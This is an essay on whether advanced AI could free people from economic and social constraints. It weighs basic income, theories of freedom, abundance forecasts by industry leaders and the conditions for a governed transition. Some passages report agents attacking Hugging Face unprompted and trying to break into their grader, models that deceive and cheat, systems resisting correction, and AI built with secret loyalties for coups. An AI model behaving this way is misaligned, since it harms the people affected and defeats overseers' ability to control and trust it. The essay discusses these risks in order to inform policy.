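# Using advanced AI to free people from economic and social constraints, and the conditions for a controlled transition

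## What it would mean to be freed from economic and social constraints

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do most of the work people now do for pay. Some people hope that this would let everyone live as they choose, without having to sell their labour or depend on an employer, a family or a place of birth. The hope is older than computers, and people who take it seriously disagree about it. Some expect cheap and plentiful goods to bring this freedom about largely on their own. Others think it depends on a slow, well-governed transition, or on building new institutions first. Still others expect most people to lose power once nobody needs their work. They disagree partly about economics and technology, and partly about what would count as being free.

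### Two kinds of constraint

An economic constraint is a limit on how a person can live that comes from lacking income or having to work for it. A social constraint is a limit that comes from other people: dependence on a family or an employer, prejudice, norms, gatekeeping, or law. In most people's lives, the two are hard to separate.

A billing clerk in an American city might dislike her work and have a manager who changes her shifts at a day's notice and mocks her in front of colleagues. She stays because her wage pays the rent and her job provides health insurance. She has a chronic illness, so even a few months without cover would be dangerous. The rent is an economic constraint and the manager is a social one, but he can treat her this way largely because she cannot afford to quit. Social arrangements can also strengthen economic constraints. Other people created the American laws and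 customs that tie health insurance to employment, and these make it harder for her to leave.

Money would remove much of this. With a year's rent saved and her own insurance, she could quit tomorrow, and a manager who knew that might treat her better even if she stayed. But if her family expects the unmarried daughter to look after her father, or if local employers throw away applications from people with her surname, having more money would not change that. It also matters who supplies the money. If her brother pays the rent only as long as she lives the way he approves of, she depends on him instead of her employer.

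### Three ideas of freedom

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs distinguishes the legal right to do something from the means to do it. The clerk has the formal freedom to resign because no law stops her. Real freedom, in his sense, requires both the legal right and the means to do what one might want to do. The word "might" matters because without it a person could become freer just by wanting less. *Justifying Basic Income* (Gough, 1996), a review of Van Parijs's theory, lists his three conditions for a free society: a well-enforced structure of rights, each person's ownership of herself, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do whatever she might want to do. Since not everyone's opportunity can be maximised at once, Van Parijs gives priority to whoever has least. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, he writes that justice requires maximising the minimum level of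 real freedom. He would therefore prefer an arrangement that gives two people opportunities worth 15 and 60 to one that gives them 10 and 100. He would prefer 16 and 200 to either, so he accepts a good deal of inequality when it raises the minimum.

He proposes a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a test of means or work. Van Parijs and Vanderborght explain in *Basic income* that each test can create a trap. A means-tested benefit that shrinks by one euro for every euro earned amounts to a 100 per cent tax on low pay, which traps people in unemployment. A benefit that depends on willingness to work traps people in employment, because they cannot refuse a bad job. Removing both tests makes it easier to accept a job and easier to refuse one, and the clerk needs to be able to refuse. She might also use the money to take a pleasanter job at lower pay, which Van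 Parijs (1995), in *Real Freedom for All*, counts among the main benefits of an unconditional income.

How much the clerk gains depends on the size of the income. Van Parijs and Vanderborght do not require a basic income to cover basic needs, and they cite proposals of about €600 a month for Belgium and €500 for France. That would improve her bargaining position without paying her rent. Partly for this kind of reason, *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income* (2024) rejects real freedom as the foundation and proposes "effective control self-ownership", an idea of freedom that requires an income large enough to meet a person's basic needs. Even a modest sum may matter most to people in the worst jobs, though. In il manifesto's interview *Basic income is a utopia of freedom*, Van Parijs predicts that a former Italian labour minister would go on working just as much on €5,000 a month, whereas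 her cleaner might work fewer hours on far less.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that freedom should be measured by what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities, rather than by what they have. He counts only things that a person "has reason to value", in a sentence quoted in Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view* (2014). Two people with equal incomes can have very different capabilities, because they differ in how well they can convert money into things they can do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates this with a bicycle. How much it helps someone get around depends on her body, whether she learned to ride, whether local custom lets women cycle, and whether the roads are decent. The clerk's illness works in the same way. She has to spend part of any income on medicine before anything else,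 so a cheque that frees her healthy colleague may not free her.

Sen also considers which options a person can have together. The encyclopedia's example is a poor single parent who can either hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. Each option is open on its own, so assessing them separately would miss the problem.

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, understands freedom as non-domination, an idea he takes from the Roman republic and its later admirers. It means not being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* develops at length, is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that the slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows, because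 the master still decides how much to allow. He finds it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of interference, since the slave would then count as fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to humour the master. On Pettit's view, the clerk would still be unfree under a manager who never raised his voice, if he could make her life miserable whenever he liked and she could not afford to leave.

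### An income that someone else can withdraw

Suppose the clerk has left her job because a company with very productive AI systems pays her $60,000 a year. She does nothing in return. Under its terms, the company can stop her payments at any time and for any reason, though it has never stopped anyone's.

By Van Parijs's standard she has gained a great deal, since she has both time and means. But his first condition is that rights are enforced, and she has no right to next month's payment. This also makes it harder for her to plan to retrain or raise a child, which takes years of income. If there were a one-in-twenty chance each year that the company would stop paying her, the chance of the payments lasting twenty years would be 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. An enforceable contract would give her most of the security she lacks.

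Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* reports three cases that Sen put to Pettit, which come close to the clerk's situation. In the first, a disabled woman has no help and cannot leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her, out of goodwill, and she goes out whenever she wants. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen holds that she is free to move around in both the second and third cases, because she really can go out. By the same reasoning, the clerk has the capability to live as she likes for as long as the payments arrive.

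On Pettit's view the clerk is unfree because she depends on the company's goodwill, just as the woman with the volunteers depends on theirs. Even if the company has never missed a payment, it could stop tomorrow, so she has reason to be careful about what she says about it in public. Sen's reply has some force here. If we call the woman unfree both when nobody helps her and when volunteers always do, we miss a difference that matters enormously to her. We miss a similar difference if we call the clerk unfree both when she has no income and when she has one that can be revoked. Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, but those degrees do not measure how much a person is able to do.

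The two sides disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Qizilbash points out that self-respect can be one of the things a person values, so if living on another's goodwill damages it, Sen's approach can count that harm without borrowing from Pettit's. Several philosophers have also objected that non-domination is just security against interference under another name. If they are right, Pettit's complaint about the company is the same as Van Parijs's, and lowering the risk would resolve it. Pettit replies that a reliably kind master gives his subjects security but is still their master. He wants to take power away from the master or make the subjects less dependent on him.

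For the clerk, that could happen in two ways, which correspond to two accounts of when power is arbitrary. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when effective and publicly known rules control it, so a court that could order the company to pay would be enough. On the other, the people affected have to share control, so she and the other recipients would need a say in the rules. Likewise, a state that can cancel an income by decree dominates the people who live on it unless they control the state together. Van Parijs and Pettit would therefore both turn the payment into a right, though for Pettit the right is worth little unless its holder can defend it against the payer.

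### Marx and Keynes on the end of necessity

Karl Marx gave the hope of freedom from economic and social constraints one of its best-known forms in the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894, after Marx's death. Marx divides life into two realms. In the realm of necessity, people work because they have to. This realm never disappears, since every society must wrestle with nature to feed and house itself, but people can run it together, rationally and with the least effort. The realm of freedom lies beyond it, where people develop their powers as an end in itself. Marx names a shorter working day as the basic prerequisite for this freedom.

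Marx's arithmetic shows how the working day could shrink. Suppose that in a twelve-hour day, workers spend nine hours producing what they live on and three producing a surplus. If they become productive enough to cover their own needs in three hours, they can still do three hours of surplus labour in a six-hour day. Higher productivity makes the shorter day possible but doesn't guarantee it. Under capitalism the surplus goes to the owners of capital, and Marx regards the work that produces it as forced, even if the contract looks free, and would have seen the clerk's work the same way.

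The economist John Maynard Keynes expected the same release without a change of ownership. At the start of the Great Depression, Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. This requires annual growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. He called unemployment caused by labour-saving methods "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, to be solved or nearly solved, provided that there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

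The argument distinguishes absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought that people could satisfy them. Relative needs are met by rising above others, and they may have no limit. The famous fifteen-hour week is a minor part of the argument. Keynes expected people to be so used to work that they would still want a little of it, and he thought three hours a day, shared as widely as possible, would be enough for most of them. He worried more about whether ordinary people could live well with the rest of their time.

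### What happened to incomes and hours

*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) separates Keynes's prediction into two forecasts, a rapid rise in productivity and a sharp fall in the working week. The first has proved largely correct. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per head rose more than fourfold in Britain and about fivefold in the United States between 1930 and 2008, and it has risen further in both countries since. Output grew this much even though Keynes had assumed no major war and no large increase in population, and there has since been a world war and the world's population has roughly quadrupled.

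Working hours have fallen much more slowly than Keynes predicted. A full-time week in British industry was about 48 hours in 1930, and full-time employees in Britain now work about 37. At that pace, the fifteen-hour week is nearly two centuries away. The comparison is a little unfair to Keynes because people have taken some of their extra leisure as longer schooling, holidays and retirement, but not enough to close the 22-hour gap.

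Output per head is now high enough that eight or nine hours of work a week would, on average, produce a 1930 British income. Almost nobody lives that way, and economists have offered several reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the typical person received less than the average gain. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that Keynes failed to foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. This fits the clerk, who cannot cut her hours because she needs all of her pay, but it fits her company's lawyers less well. If low income were the only reason people still work long hours, the highest earners would have cut their hours first, yet many of them work very long weeks.

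Keynes's idea of relative needs helps to explain the lawyers' long hours. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on others not having it, as with the best address or a title. When everyone's income doubles, the number of best addresses stays the same and their price goes up. People who care about such goods have to keep up with their neighbours' earnings, and anyone who drops to fifteen hours a week falls behind. Higher pay makes leisure easier to afford, but it also means losing more earnings for each hour off, and the second effect can cancel the first. People also keep working because they now regard newer goods, such as air travel and modern medicine, as part of an ordinary life, and because many of them like their jobs.

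The last reason is that employers mostly offer jobs with fixed hours, while Keynes wrote as if people would choose their own. Training and insuring a worker costs about the same whether she works 15 hours a week or 40, so a firm would rather have one full-time clerk than three part-time ones. Even a clerk who wanted Keynes's 15-hour week and could have lived on the pay could not have gotten it.

Nobody has shown how much of the gap each of these explains, but they have different consequences for a richer future. If distribution was the obstacle, sharing the gains more widely should shorten hours. If people were competing for position, more output will not help much, because the competition grows with it.

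### What AI adds to the old hope

Keynes's machines made workers more productive, and workers received part of the gain as wages. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people, would break that link. If it were cheap, employers would have little reason to hire anyone. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is still more than half in most rich countries, but it might then fall a long way. Goods might become so cheap that a small income would buy a high standard of living, which writers on the subject call abundance, but people without capital would still need a source of that income.

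In a controlled transition, people deliberately govern the pace and safety of the move to transformative AI and the distribution of its gains. This definition leaves open who governs, which matters because a company could manage every step with great care and still be able to revoke the clerk's income. The case for an unconditional income does not depend on AI, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght say explicitly that theirs does not rest on the claim that robots are coming. AI would make such an income more important, because a person who can no longer sell her labour has lost the alternative that once let her turn a benefactor down.

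No AI system met the definition of transformative AI in October 2026, although the best had improved greatly at work done on a computer. METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people on the same tasks, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its systems could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. AI systems do worse on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,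 Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These tests also don't cover nursing, cooking or bricklaying, which are part of "nearly all economically valuable work".

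## The view that abundance will make work optional

Some people who build and finance AI expect it to master the remaining kinds of work and make goods so plentiful that nobody has to take a job. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the boldest version of this claim. On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch for technology executives, he told reporters that an "age of abundance" was by far the most likely outcome. He said people would have "universal high income" rather than just a basic one, according to Free Press Journal's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*.

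Musk's example was healthcare. He said that with robots and superintelligence, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk replied that jobs have always changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, compares this exchange with American figures. The United States spent $14,775 per person on health in 2024, nearly double the average for similarly wealthy countries, yet 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance throughout 2025. The reporter's objection could apply to the billing clerk, who gets her insurance through her job.

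Musk did not explain how "universal high income" differed from a basic income when he used the phrase in 2023. Gulf News takes him to mean that machines would produce enough to give everyone a much higher standard of living. He may not have a payment in mind. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that money would stop mattering by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He reasoned that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that machines would make more of both than anyone could consume. Yet he also spoke at the White House of an enormous demand for workers (Infobae, 2026, *Elon Musk pronosticó qué pasará con los trabajos*). Both claims could be true if most people keep their jobs for some years and later stop needing them.

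Others who share the hope differ about how much people would still work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to invent new jobs. The investor Vinod Khosla imagines machines providing housing, food and transport almost free, leaving few jobs in those fields. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance". The view requires only that people could live well without a job, whether or not they chose to have one.

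### From cheap expertise to cheap goods

In Khosla Ventures' *A Roadmap to AI Utopia*, Khosla estimates that within 25 years AI will be able to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs. He expects the services of doctors, lawyers, tutors and engineers to become nearly free. A human doctor can see only so many patients, so each consultation has to pay for part of her salary, but once a company has built an AI doctor, another consultation costs only the computing power it uses.

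That cost has fallen quickly. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (quoted in Willison 2025). His example was the price of processing a token (a fragment of text), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually approach the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity would power nearly 20,000 queries.

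The next step requires robots, because physical work such as laying bricks or lifting patients takes more than cheap advice. Altman supposes that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Each generation would need less human labour than the one before, so its price would fall. Khosla thinks there could be a billion two-legged robots in 25 years. He told Fortune (2026) that people would pay a few hundred dollars a month for one, as they now do for a leased car.

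In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argues that most goods should become cheap once machines supply the labour, because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. His example is a house that robots build with solar power from materials on the site. It would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap to rent if other robots had made them. He asks readers to imagine everything halving in price every two years for decades. After ten years, prices would be one thirty-second of their original level.

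Altman admits that in the United States, televisions and computers have become cheaper while housing, healthcare and higher education have become much more expensive. The clerk struggles to pay for those last three. He believes AI will reverse the increases. But the house in his example is built "on land you already own", and the clerk owns none. Altman also expects land to rise in value because its supply is fixed. Robots could make her building cheaper to construct and maintain, but the part of her rent that pays for its location might go up.

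The argument also assumes that sellers compete. If many firms rent out robots, each can win customers by charging less, until the price falls close to the cost of energy, materials and land. A single firm that owned all the good robots could charge slightly less than a human worker and keep the difference, so its customers would gain little from the abundance. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", which suggests he doesn't expect this to happen by itself.

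### A tenth of a much larger output

If output per person grew to ten times today's level, a government could give everyone today's average income by collecting a tenth of output and dividing it equally. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts American output per head at about $75,000. Tenfold growth would raise that to $750,000, and a 10 per cent levy would then pay every adult and child $75,000 a year, which today would take the country's entire output.

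More generally, if output per person is *g* times today's, giving everyone *b* times today's average takes a share *b/g* of output. If output per person grew tenfold, giving everyone half of today's average would take 5 per cent of output. The share falls as output per person grows, so a modest tax could eventually fund a transfer that would ruin a country today.

How soon this happens depends on growth. Khosla supposes that American growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 5 per cent and stays there for 50 years, which would multiply output by about 11.5. Paying everyone today's average income would then take just under 9 per cent of output. At 2 per cent growth, output would multiply by only 2.7, and the same payment would take 37 per cent. Economists disagree widely about which path is more likely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add only about 1 per cent to the economy by 2035.

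Khosla also argues from prices. He told Fortune that by 2040, $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today, including a house, education, food and healthcare. Prices would have to fall by about 15 per cent every year until then. This is the same gain as tenfold output, so counting both would be a mistake. If money incomes stayed the same while prices fell by nine tenths, a tenth of the average income would buy what the whole of it buys now. Falling prices also explain why Altman predicted in March 2026, as Fortune reported, that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", since people could have far more while spending less.

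The amount each person would receive from a tenth of output depends on whose output is shared. Amodei puts output per head in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000. If it grew tenfold and African governments shared out a tenth, each person would receive $2,000 a year, and place of birth would matter as much as it does now. If American output also grew tenfold, about 1 per cent of it would pay everyone in sub-Saharan Africa the same $2,000. Keeping Musk's promise to "everyone in the world" would therefore require transfers between countries, which would be cheap but which nobody would be obliged to make.

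### Machines of Loving Grace

Amodei's October 2024 essay remains the most detailed statement of the hope. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

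Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists say that a factor of production has low marginal returns when something else is limiting output. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence and looks for what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. A cleverer experimenter can't make cells grow faster, and particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, physical laws set absolute limits, and human laws and habits slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Over time, people can use intelligence to get around some of these limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces months of work on animals.

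He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers limits the number of such discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI scientists could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must wait for others to finish.

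His list of consequences includes preventing or curing nearly all infectious disease, reducing cancer by 95 per cent or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He supports the last by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, although much of that gain came from saving children, which is a different problem from slowing old age. He calls all of this guesswork. His most doubtful assumption is that many clever AI scientists would make many important discoveries. When Kirgis and colleagues assessed research by AI agents in July 2026, the agents were not yet good at choosing and completing open-ended work. But if he is even partly right, a cure might help the clerk more than a cheque would. She could leave her job without fearing a few months uninsured, and she would no longer have to spend part of any income on medicine.

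Amodei expects similar progress in his second area, neuroscience and mental health, where he thinks most mental illness could become curable. He is less confident about areas where the benefits depend more on how people treat each other. In his third area, economic development, he hopes about half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is 20 per cent annual growth across the developing world. Ten years of that would multiply incomes by about six and bring those in sub-Saharan Africa close to China's present level. In the fourth area, peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy, since it can improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as public services.

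The fifth area is work and meaning. Amodei thinks people would find meaning without economically useful work, because they get it mostly from relationships and already enjoy many things that they do badly, even when others do them better. He is more worried about income. At first, he argues, people would do well even if AI took over 90 per cent of a job, because they could do far more of the remaining tenth. Eventually AI would become so capable and cheap that this would no longer hold, and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

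He suggests several replacements without committing to any. A large basic income might be a small part of the answer. AI systems might instead run a capitalist economy and distribute resources to people according to what the systems judged worth rewarding, on principles ultimately derived from human values. The clerk might be rich under this arrangement, but she would still have to please whoever judged her. In Pettit's terms, she would have changed masters, unless she and everyone else could control the standards by which they were judged.

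### What Amodei has revised

By January 2026 Amodei was much less hopeful about work. *The Adolescence of Technology* still describes how workers can do more of whatever a machine leaves undone, but he now bets "pretty strongly" against AI following that pattern. Developers identify their models' weaknesses and train the next version to fix them, often within months, so the share of work left for people keeps shrinking. In 2024 he had also relied on comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker can still profitably trade with a more productive one. He now thinks it offers little protection if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile. He repeats his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

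If anything, he has become more optimistic about growth. He writes that the earlier essay suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible, but that essay mentioned 20 per cent only as a dream for developing countries.

The most important change is in his view of politics. In 2024 he expected rich democracies to share new medical technology because citizens would demand it and their governments would respond. In 2026 he worries that citizens may lose this influence, since democracy depends partly on the economy needing their work. He wants progressive taxation and hopes it would provide more time. He no longer counts on public demand to spread the gains, although the calculation about the tenth depends on someone spreading them.

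### Who hands over the income

A company that needs no workers pays no wages, so someone would have to persuade or force its owners to share its earnings. When Musk said in July that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He explains this condition in his own essay. If AI cut the cost of medical care by 90 per cent, people would have to use ten times as much of it to keep total spending on doctors' pay the same. He thinks this unlikely, since people "won't break more bones because orthopedic care is cheaper". Cheaper care would therefore take away doctors' income, and Khosla concludes that his vision is possible only with something like a universal basic income.

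Albert Wenger, an investor who writes the blog Continuations, believes that abundance is achievable and calls it a beautiful goal. He objects that its advocates treat AI as a *deus ex machina* that settles everything, and so leave out power. They assume that AI systems will do what people want, which ignores the power of the systems themselves. They also overlook the owners of capital, who are already few and would receive a growing share of the gains. Wenger wants a universal basic income and a right for each person to have an AI agent loyal to that person rather than to a company or a government.

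The criticism fits Musk best, since at the White House he answered a question about access to healthcare with a remark about the history of jobs. It is unfair to Altman, who warned in 2021 that most people would end up worse off than they were then if policy did not adapt. He proposed an annual 2.5 per cent tax on large companies and private land, which he calculated could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He has since lost some faith in fixed cash payments, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. In April 2026, Fortune reported, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies.

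Wenger asks why powerful people would adopt these proposals for sharing wealth. Altman argues that the policy would be so popular that politicians would gain by supporting it. He cites Franklin Roosevelt, who during the Great Depression created a social safety net that had seemed impossible five years earlier. Khosla argues that "capitalism operates by the permission of democracy", so voters can decide how to divide the gains. He also thinks that competition among many AI systems would prevent any one group from gaining control, and that the heads of technology companies depend on markets and public opinion.

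Competition between AI companies would help keep prices down, but it would not give the clerk a share in any of them. Khosla's appeal to democracy is stronger, because voters have often forced the rich to pay for schools, pensions and hospitals. But his own essay also describes what happened after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, when Americans got cheaper goods and many factory workers lost their jobs, yet politicians did little for those workers. They could still vote, and the country could have afforded to compensate them.

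American output per person grew fivefold between 1930, when Keynes wrote, and 2008, so a fifth of output in 2008 would have given everyone the average income of 1930. No American government introduced such a payment. Governments did come to spend roughly that share of output on pensions, healthcare and benefits, but mostly on people who were old, ill or poor enough to qualify. A healthy adult who wanted to stop working could not live on any of it. Tenfold growth might likewise make a general income affordable without leading governments to introduce one.

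Even if a government introduced the payment, recipients would need to be able to keep it. Altman suggests a constitutional amendment limiting how far his tax could rise or fall, partly to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". The lower limit would protect the clerk if a government wanted to cut her off. But the upper limit would protect company owners by preventing her and other voters from raising the tax beyond it, which would give her less control over the income she lived on.

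## The view that freedom depends on a paced and governed transition

Some people expect AI to produce enough for everyone to live without a job, but doubt that this abundance would make anyone free by default. They fear that accidents, coups or neglect could keep most people from enjoying it. They therefore want governments and AI companies to control how fast AI improves, and to decide before the transition who will hold power and wealth after it. Amodei now belongs to this group. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he calls on the whole industry to slow down.

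### Technology that outpaces the law

Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He had previously supported only transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He worried that a more detailed law, written before anyone knew what form the dangers would take, would target the wrong ones. He changed his mind when Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview turned out to pose a real threat to computer security.

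He now wants regulators to treat the most powerful models like airliners. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

By September, Amodei thought the industry also had to slow down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and he believed progress had become much faster since the summer. During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but he fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

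He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He believes even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start setting voluntary standards at once, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,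 Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The weakest part of Amodei's case is his claim that careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time.

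In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought make a broader version of the argument about speed that does not depend on Amodei's forecasts. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people still deliberated at their usual speed. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

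MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all such problems to superintelligent AI, because some decisions will come before it can help. For example, people will already have settled who controls the AI by the time they can ask it for advice.

### What a good transition would involve

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then at Oxford, try to describe a good transition without first choosing a political ideology. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, should change the priorities people already have. For instance, people who disagree about how much economic equality matters today can each ask whether it should matter more to them once machines do nearly all the work.

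Their criteria cover efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency concerns the size of the gains. They want progress to come soon enough to benefit people now alive, but they also want safe AI, little chaos during the transition, and a way to intervene if rivalry threatens a catastrophe.

Allocation concerns who gets the gains. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI to a share of the benefits of superintelligence, because she would share the risk of creating it. In their example, 5 per cent of world output pays everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, which would require the world economy to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years. The example therefore depends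 on AI raising growth enormously.

Proponents of this view argue that in a world made rich by advanced AI, whether the rich gave away 1 or 10 per cent of their wealth would matter less than whether they gave anything at all. They also want to spread power widely, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives and otherwise control nothing.

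Under population, they consider digital minds, which might be able to suffer and which their makers could copy in vast numbers. Under process, they ask for decision-makers who understand the technology, can admit a serious mistake, and can act faster than treaty negotiations usually allow. They present all these as directions in which to push policy and do not claim the list is complete.

### Six conditions

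Six conditions recur among writers who hold this view, although no single writer lists exactly these six. The most basic is that AI systems act as people intend. If the systems pursued other goals and became able to resist correction, people could lose control of both the economy and the armed forces, and the billing clerk's legal right to an income would be worthless. Competition makes this loss of control more likely. Bostrom and colleagues describe developers who race to be first and therefore spend less on safety research, refuse delays, and avoid controls that slow their systems down.

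The next condition is that no small group seizes control, because perfectly obedient AI would obey whoever commanded it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders such as firing on a crowd. With automated weapons and surveillance, a regime could survive without public support and keep more of the country's output for itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government later relies on. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and suggests giving judges an off switch for those used abroad.

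Income also has to reach people without jobs, because replacing workers with machines would widen inequality even if nobody intended it. Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, and he supports long-term payments to people who lose their work if demand for labour falls permanently. Without such payments, the clerk could lose her home even as robots made houses cheaper to build.

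A government can repeal such a payment, so citizens need to keep enough political leverage to punish it if it does, even after employers no longer need their labour. They could lose that leverage without a coup. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People would still vote and sign contracts, but their consent would no longer protect them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had their own qualified AI adviser. If digital minds could vote, anyone who could pay for enough copies could win an election. A democracy would have to deny those minds equal votes, restrict their creation, or accept that wealthy people could buy elections.

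People also need to be able to reverse major choices. Lock-in means fixing power, rules or values so that later generations cannot change them. In the past, a dictator's death gave his subjects a chance of something better. But AI systems do not age, and a ruler could put copies of the same loyal system in every office. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden and colleagues, describes how an institution could store its goals digitally, check the copies against each other for errors, and have AI systems enforce those goals for an extremely long time.

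Well-meaning people could cause lock-in too. Many societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, as MacAskill discusses in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), so a world government that had fixed its values in 1700 might have kept it forever. He therefore wants people to keep their options open while they work out what they should value. This conflicts with the clerk's need for security, since a right that nobody can take away is also a kind of lock-in. A constitution could reduce the conflict by protecting her right to some income and a vote, while leaving the amount of income and the tax that pays for it to ordinary elections.

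The last condition is that states coordinate. A country that slows down alone may let a less careful one overtake it, and fear of this could lead every country to cut its safety testing. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and offers benefits that attract new members.

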